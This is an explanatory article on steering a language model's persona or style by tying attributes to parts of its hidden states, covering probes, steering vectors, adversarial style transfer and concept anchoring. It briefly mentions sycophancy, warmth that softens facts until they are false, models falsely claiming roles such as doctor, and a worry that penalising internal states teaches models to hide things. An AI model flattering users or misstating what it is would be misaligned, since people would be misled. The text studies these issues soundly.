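# Controlling a language model's persona or style through auxiliary representation losses, and the side effects

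## Personas, styles and the internal states of a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants usually shape how the assistant sounds by writing instructions for it or training it further on examples. In a newer and much less tested approach, developers add a penalty during training that ties a named property of the text, such as politeness or warmth, to a chosen part of the numbers inside the model. They then try to turn the property on or off by changing those numbers. The penalty is called an *auxiliary representation loss* because it is added to the usual training objective and acts on the model's internal representation of the text. Most direct tests of the idea have used topics, such as whether a text is about dogs, rather than style, so much of the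 evidence about personas comes from related methods.

### How a model predicts and learns

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program running the model picks one of these, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces the whole answer, including any jokes or apologies.

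Training measures the model's error by comparing its predictions with the token that actually came next in the text. The *cross-entropy loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the token was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82; if it was "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. The model's weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine its behaviour. *Gradient descent* calculates which way a small change to each weight would lower the average loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. Developers first do this on a very large body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set chosen for a purpose, for example instructions paired with good responses.

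The cross-entropy loss has no term for attributes such as courtesy. A model fine-tuned on courteous letters becomes courteous because it learns to predict the next token in those letters, and it is unknown where in the model the courtesy is represented.

Most current chat models are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers, typically 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and the list that the model holds for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. Phi-3-Mini, a small model, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 3,072 numbers.

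Each layer has two components that read this list, called the *residual stream*, and add their output to it. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward network does further computation on each token separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the list into probabilities for the next token. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it, so changing the list at a middle layer can change what the model writes.

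### Directions, probes and steering

A *direction* is a fixed vector in the space of hidden states along which some attribute gets stronger or weaker. Researchers have found such directions empirically for many behaviours, though there are exceptions. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness and refusal among the behaviours that lie along roughly straight lines in the residual stream.

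Suppose each hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands. The hidden states average (3, 2) for replies that sound warm and (1, 1) for replies that sound flat. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the *mean difference*, (2, 1). Suppose also that, among replies of the same kind, the two numbers vary independently, with a variance of 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The first might vary more because it also depends on the reply's length.

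A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from hidden states. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers and compares it with a threshold. It should give less weight to the noisy number. Fisher's discriminant, the classical method, does this by dividing the gap in each number by that number's variance, which gives weights of 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/1 = 1. The average flat reply then scores 1.5 and the average warm reply 3.5, so the midway threshold is 2.5.

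*Steering* changes a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. If a flat reply's state is (1, 1), adding the mean difference moves it to (3, 2), the warm average, and the later layers compute from there. Adding 1.6 times the probe's weights instead moves it to (1.8, 2.6). The probe gives both results the same warmth score, 3.5, but the second change is mostly in the number that differs less between warm and flat replies. Experiments are needed to find out whether the later layers process that change as warmth.

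In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested directions ranging from the discriminant to the mean difference, for truthfulness and sentiment, on three models of 8 to 12 billion weights. They compared the directions at equal side effect, measured as the shift in next-token predictions on neutral sentences, so that no direction could win merely by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and attribute, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing. *Probes*, the lecture slides from Stanford's CS 221M, makes the same point with an example about students. Those who pass the final exam hand in more assignments and have higher grades, and the two are correlated. A classifier fitted to such data may predict exam results well and still imply that a professor should raise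 grades while having students hand in less work.

Researchers use the same subtraction for character traits. A *persona vector* is the mean hidden state on text that shows a trait minus the mean on text that shows its opposite. Despite its name, it describes a single trait rather than a whole persona.

### Style, tone, trait and persona

Researchers use words like "persona" and "style" loosely. For example, *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) counts sadness, brevity, rap and writing in French as styles. Here, an *attribute* is any named property of text that someone can label, and the other terms are kinds of attribute or bundles of them. *Topic* is what a text is about. *Style* is how something is said, including wording, register, length and layout. *Tone* is the part of style that carries expressed feeling or an attitude towards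 the reader. A *trait* is a tendency that shows across subjects and can affect what a model claims or does, such as agreeableness or sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). A *persona* is a set of traits, manners and self-descriptions that a model shows together across subjects.

This last definition is close to the one in *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which describes a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across responses and distinguishes it from the prompt that elicits it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, each with goals, a writing style and a personality, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers a geometric hypothesis in which trait directions span a space and personas are stable regions in it. If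 that is right, a switch that controls one trait direction would not generally move the model into a persona's region.

One can tell the terms apart by comparing different answers to the same question. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* shows how a small Llama model, fine-tuned separately towards several personalities, answers a question about where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version mocks the user's bodybuilding ambitions and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone, but all the versions refuse. They differ mostly in style, though their advice also differs a little, since the sarcastic version mentions legal supplements and the caring one suggests healthier approaches.

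A persona can cause a much larger shift. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared encyclopedia articles that two models wrote on the same subjects under different political personas. The personas changed which people the articles centred on, while the use of function words ("the", "of", "but") stayed almost identical. GPT-5-mini's section headings hardly overlapped between personas, while Llama-3.3-70B's stayed nearly the same. How much a persona changes an article therefore also depends on the model.

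Some cases sit on the border.

Pirate speech is a style if a model explains income tax correctly but adds "arr" and "ye", and it becomes a persona if the model also says it has a ship and sees little wrong with stealing. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) classes pirates as persona archetypes, and its results give some reason to distinguish archetypes from personality traits. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had another model score the results from 0 to 100. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting, but only 67.1 on archetypes, compared with 88.7 for prompting. Their explanation is that a pirate needs a particular vocabulary and body of knowledge, which steering along one direction does not supply. However, the ranking of traits above archetypes is uncertain, because archetypes reached higher peaks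 than personality traits when they varied the steering strength.

*Brevity* can be labeled by word count alone, but it affects content as well as style. A shorter answer leaves things out, and caveats may be the first to go. Developers also don't want every answer to be equally brief. Jurafsky and Martin quote the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (the standing instructions placed before every conversation), which calls for concise replies to very simple questions and thorough ones to complex questions. A single on-off switch for brevity would not suit that instruction.

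*Warmth* can be a tone or a trait, and the two are easy to confuse because they produce the same words. The same system prompt specifies a "natural, warm, and empathetic" tone for emotional or casual conversations. If a model delivers an unwelcome fact kindly, its tone is warm. If it softens the fact until it is no longer true, or agrees with a mistake to spare someone's feelings, warmth has become a trait that changes the content of its answers. A label of "warm" on training text does not show which of these the labeller meant.

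A model that calls itself a doctor is describing itself falsely, which goes beyond style whatever its tone. Using medical vocabulary alone would only change its register. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told models to play 275 roles. They counted a model as *fully* role-playing if it took on the role and never mentioned being an AI, and as *somewhat* role-playing if it showed features of the role but still identified as an AI. For roles near the ordinary assistant, such as lawyer, unsteered models typically role-played only somewhat, offering legal advice as a language model. Steering them away from their default Assistant state made them more likely to claim the role outright.

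### Four ways of changing how a model speaks

| Means | What it changes | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The text the model reads, and through it the hidden states | In each conversation |
| Steering | Hidden states directly, at chosen layers and tokens | While the model runs |
| Fine-tuning on example text | The weights, with no say over where the attribute sits inside the model | Before use |
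| Loss on hidden states | The weights, with a chosen part of the hidden state tied to the attribute | Before use; developers can then overwrite that part while the model runs |

Prompting is the baseline to beat, since it needs almost no resources and works well. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found it better than steering overall across personality, sentiment and language features. Steering could match or beat prompting only when the target was coarse, and it fell further behind as requests became more specific. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that steering allows explicit choices of direction, strength, layer and token position, but that these choices do not reliably improve the balance between control and quality. One possible reason, given in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), is that a prompt strongly changes the hidden states of some tokens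 and barely changes others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce. In Bas and Novak's tests, steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the question, while prompted answers scored about 80.

Fine-tuning can be less reliable than a system prompt at producing a requested style. Xu and Sheng compared a system prompt, fine-tuning on preferred responses, and a one-off edit that writes a style direction into the weights without training. Averaged over eight styles on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the prompt produced the requested style 99% of the time, the edit 95% and fine-tuning 82%. Their figures show the edit adhering better than the prompt only for mixtures such as pessimistic and poetic, though they claim this advantage more broadly. The case for putting a style into the weights depends more on whether the style persists. Lambert reports that models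 given a persona by system prompt drop it easily when told to break character, and that personas hold up better when character training builds them into the weights.

A loss on hidden states is meant to train a permanent control into a model that can still be switched on and off, as steering can. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) trained Phi-3-Mini with the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on 16 of the 3,072 numbers in each hidden state, so that those 16 would indicate whether the text called for dogs, cats, animals, food or programming. They then overwrote the 16 numbers while the model answered a request for a funny story. The story was about a dog learning to code when they forced animals, dogs and programming on, and had an owl and a squirrel when animals was on and dogs was off. Ye and Cui chose the location before training, so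 they did not have to search for a direction afterwards, as ordinary steering requires. However, all five attributes were topics, which are easier to label and to spot in the output than a trait like warmth.

Anyone who wants to set a persona this way therefore has three questions to answer. The first is whether overwriting the marked numbers changes what the model writes, since the model may fill them in correctly but compute its answer from the rest. The second is whether the control lasts through long conversations, users who push against it, and further training. The third is what else changes with the persona, such as accuracy, refusals, readiness to agree, and fluency.

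## What it means to tie an attribute to part of a representation

To tie an attribute to part of a representation is to train a model until the values in that part follow the attribute's label. The designer has five things to settle: which examples carry the label, where in the hidden state the attribute goes, what penalty a wrong value incurs, how heavily that penalty counts against next-token prediction, and which of the model's weights it may change. The penalty enters the training objective as a second term:

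total loss = token loss + weight × representation loss

The token loss is the usual cross-entropy. The representation loss depends only on the hidden states and the label, so the next token does not affect it when those are fixed.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer reserves two coordinates of one layer's hidden state for formal tone. Both should equal 4 on formal text and 0 on all other text. If they equal 1 and 3 on a formal letter, the errors are −3 and −1, and the mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. With a weight of 0.1, this adds 0.5 to the total loss.

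The gradient on a coordinate is the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases. For a mean of two squared errors, it equals the error itself, because the 2 from differentiating the square cancels the 2 in the mean. The gradients are therefore −3 and −1, or −0.3 and −0.1 after weighting. Because both are negative, increasing either coordinate would lower the loss, so gradient descent pushes both up, the first three times as strongly.

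Training moves the coordinates toward their targets by changing the weights that produce them. Suppose one of those weights multiplies an input of 2 in computing the first coordinate, and the loss's gradient with respect to that coordinate is −0.3. The weight's gradient is then −0.3 × 2 = −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight grows by 0.06, which raises the coordinate for the same text by 0.12, from 1 to 1.12. Many such steps, over many formal and informal texts, bring the coordinates close to their targets.

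The token loss also contributes a gradient to the same coordinates. If it contributed +0.3 to the first one, it would cancel the penalty's contribution and the coordinate would stay at 1. The balance between the two depends on the penalty's weight. If the weight is too low, the attribute doesn't end up in its intended part of the representation, and if it is too high, the model predicts text less well.

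The penalty trains only the weights that help compute the hidden state, which are those at or below its layer. Later layers learn what to do with the two coordinates from the token loss alone, so a model can fill them in correctly without using them.

### Variations on the five choices

A label usually covers a whole text, such as a letter, while a hidden state corresponds to one token. One option is to give every token the letter's label. Another is to combine the model's estimates over a chunk of text into one probability and compare that with the chunk's label. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes this second approach with a language model that has a concept layer.

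The part of the representation tied to an attribute can be a set of coordinates, like the sixteen that Ye and Cui reserved in Phi-3-Mini. It can also be a direction, which need not line up with any single coordinate, or a subspace, which gives the attribute several dimensions to vary in. A direction suits an attribute that varies only in strength. A subspace may suit formality better, because a contract and a condolence letter are formal in different ways.

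Penalties differ in how tightly they constrain the hidden state. Mean squared error constrains its values. A cosine loss, which *Representation Tuning* (2024) uses to train models towards or away from honest answers, depends only on the angle between the hidden state and the chosen direction. In the example above, a state of (1, 1) would have a mean squared error of 9 but no cosine penalty, because it points the same way as (4, 4). A classifier loss, for which the designer trains a small classifier alongside the model, is looser still, because it allows any values that let the classifier tell formal from informal.

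By default, the penalty's gradient reaches every parameter used to compute the hidden state, but designers often restrict it. *Representation Tuning* applies its cosine loss to only two of the weight matrices in each attention block it tunes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* prevents the gradients of two auxiliary losses from updating anything except the component for unnamed concepts. Otherwise, training could reduce those losses by changing the rest of the model.

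### Splitting style from content

The idea predates chat assistants and comes from text style transfer, the task of rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning. Toshevska and Gievska (2021), in *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning*, list formality, politeness, offensiveness, genre, personal style and sentiment among the styles that researchers have tried to change. Few datasets pair a sentence with the same sentence in another style, so most systems had to learn from unpaired texts labeled by style. Sentiment was convenient because review sites supply star ratings. But it is an odd sort of style, because turning "great food" into "horrible food" changes what the reviewer claims. Toshevska and Gievska concede that changing sentiment may change the meaning.

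*Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (John, Bahuleyan and Mou, 2019) also uses sentiment, as a starting point in a field that had no clear definition of "style". Its model is an *autoencoder*, in which one network, the encoder, compresses a sentence into a short list of numbers, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the sentence from that list. The model splits the list into a style vector of 8 numbers and a content vector of 128, and its training adds four auxiliary losses to the usual loss on the rebuilt words.

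| Loss | Acts on | Purpose | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style classifier | Style vector | Keep sentiment in | 10 |
| Style adversary | Content vector | Keep sentiment out | 1 |
| Content classifier | Content vector | Keep content words in | 3 |
| Content adversary | Style vector | Keep content words out | 0.03 |

The gradients of the two classifier losses described above reach both the classifier and the encoder. An *adversary* is a classifier that the encoder learns to defeat. For each batch of sentences, training first updates only the adversary, so that it better predicts sentiment from the content vector. Training then freezes the adversary and updates the encoder to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible, ideally an even split between positive and negative.

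John and colleagues also had to define "content". They used the frequencies of the words in the sentence, leaving out very common words and everything on a list of sentiment words. With this definition, a separate classifier classified 93.4% of rewritten sentences as having the new sentiment, compared with 82.2% when the content target included the full vocabulary. The separation of style from content therefore depended partly on someone deciding beforehand which words were style.

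To rewrite a positive review as a negative one, John and colleagues kept its content vector and replaced its style vector with the average style vector of negative reviews. "The food is excellent and the service is exceptional" became "the food was bland and i am not thrilled with this", which is negative but no longer mentions the service.

An experiment on Yelp reviews removed the losses one group at a time. With no auxiliary losses, swapping the style vector produced the new sentiment only 10.6% of the time, so splitting the representation achieves little by itself. The style classifier alone raised this to 76.7%, the style adversary alone to 78.2%, and the two together to 91.2%. A plausible explanation is that the adversary leaves less sentiment information elsewhere in the representation, so the decoder has to get it from the style vector. But with only these two losses, the rewrites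 kept little of the original, with a word overlap of 0.171 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the two content losses raised the overlap to 0.473, and 93.4% of the rewrites showed the new sentiment, compared with 81.8% for the best earlier method. Six human raters also preferred the results, rating the strength of the sentiment change 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.63 for the best competitor.

### Whether the split was real, and whether it was needed

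John and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the finished vectors. On Yelp, these predicted sentiment with 97.4% accuracy from the style vector, and with 65.8% or 69.7% accuracy from the content vector, depending on the version of the model. Always guessing the more common sentiment would score 60.2%. They describe the content vector as only slightly better than guessing. That is fair for Yelp but generous for the Amazon reviews, where the content vector gave 67.5% or 69.3% and guessing 51.2%. The content vector still held a fair amount of information about sentiment, although it was supposed to hold none.

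Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already found the same thing in a different setting. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, using race labels inferred from wording and location. The two groups were equally common, and the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, about chance. They then trained a new classifier, with the same architecture and on the same tweets, to predict race from the trained network's representation. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary the figure had been 64.5%, so the method removed some of the information about race, but much less than the adversary's score suggested.

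This happens because the encoder only has to defeat the current adversary, which it can do by moving the information into a form that adversary has not yet learned to use. Making the adversary stronger helped somewhat. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the later classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that an adversary's score during training cannot be trusted, and that only a classifier trained afterwards can show what is left. Even if that classifier finds nothing, some information may remain that a better one could find.

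The gap between the adversary's accuracy and that of a classifier trained afterwards was far larger for sentiment. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) raised the weight on the adversarial loss in an earlier design from 0 to 10. The adversary's accuracy fell from 89% to 52%, but a classifier trained afterwards still recovered the sentiment 85% of the time.

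They then argued that rewriting does not need the separation. They used *back-translation* instead, in which the model rewrites a positive review as a negative one, then receives its own rewrite with the label "positive" and has to reproduce the original. Early in training the rewrites are so garbled that the label is the only useful information the decoder has, so it learns to use the label. The encoder's output can retain any amount of the old sentiment, provided the decoder overwrites it. Adding an adversarial loss to this system reduced accuracy from 87% to 86% and a score for overlap with the original review from 54.5 to 45.5.

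*Style Transformer* (2019) adds the objection that a single vector of limited size cannot hold the meaning of a long text. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) reports the view that separating style from content is both unnecessary and difficult, because the boundary between them is fuzzy.

This seems right for rewriting, but it is less informative for developers who want to turn a style off inside a model. A rewriting system always receives the desired style as an input, so leftover information about the old style does no harm once the decoder has learned to ignore it. But if a developer zeroes two coordinates to turn off formality and the other coordinates still carry the formality of the conversation so far, later layers may use those instead. Subramanian and colleagues said only that separation is not mandatory for controllable rewriting, not that it is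 undesirable.

### Anchoring a colour

A more recent method uses no adversary and places the attribute at a location fixed in advance. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested it on a very simple model, an autoencoder for colours. The model encodes a colour's red, green and blue values as a vector of four or five numbers, then reconstructs the colour from that vector. It rescales the vector to unit length, so only the vector's direction carries information.

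Training keeps the usual loss on the rebuilt colour and adds several *regularizers*, or penalties on the compressed list. A separation term applies to every colour and discourages crowding. It raises the cosine similarity of each pair of colours to the hundredth power, so only very similar pairs receive a substantial penalty. A similarity of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.37, while 0.9 gives less than 0.0001. An anchor term applies only to examples labelled red and equals one minus their cosine similarity to a chosen direction. If that direction is (1, 0, 0, 0), a labelled example whose first number is 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.4. For an attribute that needs more than one dimension, a subspace term penalises whatever falls outside the dimensions set aside for it. In some runs this confined vivid colours to the first two dimensions, where they formed a colour wheel.

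Very few examples need labels. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples, about 0.09%, carried the label "red". The labels were deliberately unreliable. Pure red got one only 8% of the time, and similar colours occasionally got one too. The percentage makes the labels seem a little sparser than they were, because the examples were repeated draws from only 512 distinct colours. Pure red would have come up roughly 188 times and been labelled about 15 times. Still, the model arranged the unlabelled colours sensibly around the labelled ones, with orange near red and lime far from it.

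Fraser and Wielopolski then tried to remove red in two ways. *Suppression* removes the red component of the compressed list while the model runs. Pure red has almost no other component, so the decoder falls back on its default output. If that default is mid-grey, the mean squared error for red should be 0.25, and it came out at 0.28. Lime, purple and cyan did not change. *Weight ablation* permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the first dimension. It raised the error for red to 0.33. The error for cyan, the opposite colour, also rose, to 0.34, because nothing had stopped the model from using that dimension for cyan too.

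Clean ablation therefore needed additional, label-free loss terms that push all colours away from the red dimension. These terms are strong early in training, while the model's structure is still forming, and weaken later so that the anchor can pull red into the cleared space. In the resulting model, ablation raised the error for red to 0.34, close to the 1/3 expected from a random colour, and did not affect cyan.

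These figures come from the best of 60 training runs. The researchers chose that run partly for how selectively the intervention worked. Suppression was consistently selective across all runs, but ablation varied much more. The researchers found no good fixed penalty weights for any of the experiments, so they changed the weights during training, on schedules they tuned by hand while watching the colours move.

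Some readers worried that penalising a model's internal states would teach it to hide things. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a plain-language account of the work, replies that the method does not discourage the model from representing a concept and only influences where the concept is represented. Style transfer provides a contrast that supports this reply, because there an adversarial loss does penalise the encoder for representing sentiment in the content vector. Subramanian and colleagues found that a new classifier could easily detect sentiment that the adversary no longer could.

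The same account makes the strong claim that anchoring uses geometry to limit, in advance, the side effects of removing a concept. This is plausible in the colour model, where the decoder receives only four or five numbers, so a concept confined to one of them has no other route to the output. In a transformer, the concept could still reach the output through the rest of the residual stream or through attention to earlier tokens where it appeared. Fraser and Wielopolski list resistance to this kind of bypass as an open question, along with which layers to anchor and how many labels an abstract concept would need.

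The project page *SCA2* describes a small transformer that completes colour sums such as "red + blue = purple", to be followed by small language models and then fine-tuned larger ones, with sycophancy as the leading candidate for a real target. The researchers chose the toy language so that they could attribute a failure to the method rather than to one of the many other things that can go wrong in training a language model. Early runs put red on its chosen axis with little loss of accuracy. However, when the penalty applied equally to every token in a labelled line, it pulled the other tokens towards red too. A label such as "this reply is warm" would raise the same problem.

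Tone is also harder to define than colour. A formula gives the exact redness of any colour, and it was clear in advance that suppressing red would somewhat degrade orange but not cyan. Warmth has no such formula, and nobody knows beforehand which traits are as close to warmth as orange is to red. If patience is one of them, suppressing warmth would weaken it too.

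## Recording an attribute and relying on it

An auxiliary representation loss trains a model to *record* an attribute in the marked part of its hidden states. The model *relies* on that part only if later layers use its values in a way that affects the text. A switch for formality works only if the model relies on the marked part, because otherwise overwriting the values doesn't change the text.

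*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the difference between recording a value and relying on it with a tiny network that takes three whole numbers and computes three internal values. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5 (the first two inputs added), 9 (all three added) and 4 (the last input alone). The network outputs the second of these, 9. A probe could read the sum of the first two inputs perfectly from this network, yet changing that 5 to 1,000 would leave the output at 9. Similarly, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Belinkov (2021) writes in *Probing Classifiers* that a main limitation of probes is that they reveal what information a hidden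 state contains but not whether the model uses it.

### Two tests for reliance

One test is to overwrite the marked part and watch the output. A developer can *force* the values to see whether they can control the text, for instance by setting the formality values high and checking whether the text turns formal. To see whether the model uses the values when nobody interferes, the developer can *neutralise* them by substituting zeros, averages or the values from an unrelated text, then check whether the model's ordinary predictions get worse.

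Forcing may fail even if the model can use the marked part, because the forced values may be unlike any in training. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) trained language models to write reviews from a short numerical code for four attributes, such as sentiment and type of cuisine. To request a combination, they searched for a code that the system's own classifiers would label as that combination. The search succeeded, but an outside classifier found the requested attributes in the text only 41% to 47% of the time, when chance was about 42.5%. These codes were three to seven times as far from the training codes as codes that worked. When they instead used an estimate of the average training code for each combination, the same models scored 55% to 76%. Forced values should therefore stay within the range seen in training, and the judge of the text should be independent of the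 model.

The other test uses a probe to look for copies of the attribute outside the marked part, because later layers may be using those copies instead. Such copies are common. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) split the 768 numbers in each hidden state of BERT, an older language model, into two halves. They estimated how much information each half held about a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence. The estimates were 2.2 nats for one half, 2.6 for the other and 2.7 for both together, so each half held most of the information.

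An overwriting test can also mislead when the model holds more than one copy of the same grammatical information. If the probe reads one copy and the model uses another, overwriting the probe's copy has no effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use grammar. Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of the hidden state from the probe at each training step, which pushed the probe to use every copy. Interventions guided by these probes changed the output of some models in which earlier methods had found no use of grammar.

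It is quite possible for a language model to record an attribute almost perfectly and rely on it only weakly. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a layer of labelled neurons next to a layer of unlabelled ones, and let the final predictions draw on both. On encyclopedia text in 14 categories, the labelled neurons identified the category 99% of the time. Yet forcing a category's neuron to a high value produced text in that category only 21% of the time. Sun and colleagues then added an adversary, as in style transfer, to strip the category from the unlabelled neurons. The labelled neurons were still 99% accurate, and forcing now worked 76% of the time. (Other designs build reliance into the architecture, by making predictions pass through the named concepts.)

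### Ye and Cui's sixteen dimensions

Ye and Cui used no adversary and no special architecture, and Phi-3-Mini could still form its own representations of the five topics in the 3,056 unreserved dimensions. They therefore expected to fail by default, because the model would write correct flags in the 16 reserved dimensions but not use them.

DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini wrote the training data, which consisted of 50,000 texts totaling about 100 million tokens. Each text was assigned a random subset of the five topics, and the model writing it was told to make the text require knowledge of them. A topic did not have to appear by name, so a prompt about the world's most popular domestic pet counted as "dogs".

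Each topic had one to four neighbouring dimensions. Phi-3-Mini produces two hidden states in each of its 32 layers, one after attention and one after the feedforward network, and the flags occupied the same dimensions in all of them. Training could change all 3.8 billion weights and had two stages.

In stage one, which lasted 5,000 steps, Ye and Cui wrote the correct values into the reserved dimensions themselves, at every layer, while the model learned to predict the text. In stage two they stopped supplying the values and added a *position loss*, the mean squared error between the model's own values and the correct ones:

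position loss = (1/32) Σₖ (1/16) Σᵢ (hₖᵢ − tₖᵢ)²

hₖᵢ is the value of reserved dimension i at layer k, and tₖᵢ is its target. The target is zero if the text does not involve the topic, and otherwise a fixed positive number that matches the typical size of values at that layer. Every token of the assistant's reply has the same targets. The weight on the position loss grows during stage two, so the model gradually takes over producing the flags.

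The model learned to write the flags. When the user asked "Where should I take my dog hiking?", the dimensions for animals and dogs rose sharply at layer 10 and the others stayed near zero. The first few layers never produced clean flags, presumably because they had not yet computed what the text was about. The flags were reliable from layer 5 onwards. They also appeared during the user's message, although the position loss covered only the reply.

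Forcing the flags changed the output. Besides the funny stories, Ye and Cui show four replies to the question "What's your favorite animal?" With no intervention, the model chose dogs. When they forced animals off and food on, it talked about cooking and asked about the user's favourite cuisine. With programming on instead of food, it explained recursion. In both cases the flags overrode an explicit question, so neither reply answered it. The fourth reply, with animals and dogs forced on, is much weaker evidence of the flags' effect, since the model had chosen dogs anyway.

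Ye and Cui base their claim that this control is near-total on eight completions of two prompts. They report no success rates, so the flags could fail fairly often on other prompts without contradicting their results.

They also looked for copies of the attribute outside the reserved dimensions by training linear probes on hidden states from layer 10, averaged over the tokens of each reply. The probes for the original model used all 3,072 dimensions, and those for the trained model used only the 3,056 unreserved ones.

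| Topic | Original model, all dimensions | Trained model, unreserved dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 points for the topics with flags and by 1.6 points for finance, the control. Ye and Cui conclude that the model had begun to erode its own representations of the five topics, although some information remained.

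General language ability declined slightly, as measured by perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. It rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved dimensions, to 12.04 with 64 and to 12.22 with 128. The loss itself rose from 2.40 to 2.41 with 16 dimensions and to 2.50 with 128.

### Does efficiency explain the result?

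Ye and Cui explain all this by efficiency. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards the model for writing correct flags, and nothing in it requires the model to use them.
2. The residual stream is finite, so a second copy of a topic takes up dimensions that could hold something else.
3. The flags already supply the topic reliably, which makes the second copy redundant.
4. The token loss therefore pushes the model to drop the copy and rely on the flags.

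They expect any training signal that reliably supplies an attribute at a fixed location to have the same result. If that were right, developers could install a control for almost any attribute just by training the model to record it.

The claim that nothing in training requires the flags is true of stage two at most. Suppose that half the stories following "Tell me a funny story" are about a dog and half are about a cat. When the animal is first named, a model that ignores the flags does best by giving each animal a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. A model that reads correct flags can give the right animal a probability of 1, for a loss of 0. If the prompt had already asked for a dog story, the flags would not reduce the loss.

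In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for language models that receive labels describing the upcoming text through a separate input channel. A model that ignores the labels has a higher minimum loss than one that reads them, and the difference equals the information the labels add about the upcoming text beyond what the earlier text reveals. Their models are built differently from Phi-3-Mini, but the proof depends only on what information is available, so it applies to stage one as well. Ye and Cui chose the topics at random and supplied flags describing the entire reply, including the part the model had yet to predict. Wherever a prompt left the topic open, the model could directly lower its token loss by reading the flags.

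Castillo and colleagues also have some evidence that this reward matters in practice. They cut up training documents and spliced the pieces together, which made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next and the labels more useful. In a comparison of models with about 400 million weights, splicing made their model 12.2% more steerable at maximum strength without making its text less fluent. It seemed to make steering worse in ordinary models without a label channel.

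In stage two, however, the model computes the flags from the text so far, so they cannot add information to it. Castillo and colleagues show that their own models likewise have a minimum loss no lower than an ordinary model's once they have to predict the labels themselves. A simple account of Ye and Cui's result is therefore that stage one trained the later layers to read the flags, and stage two trained the earlier layers to write them without undoing what the later layers had learned. Ye and Cui describe their two stages in a similar way, as first building dependence and then transferring responsibility. But the account conflicts with their statement that they only rewarded correct flags.

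Ye and Cui argue that they have installed real features, which the model uses in ordinary generation. The overwriting examples do not establish this, because forcing the flags at every layer is the same operation that they performed throughout stage one. A model that had learned only to respond to flags set from outside would produce the same eight completions. Neutralising the flags during ordinary generation would distinguish the two cases, but they do not report doing this.

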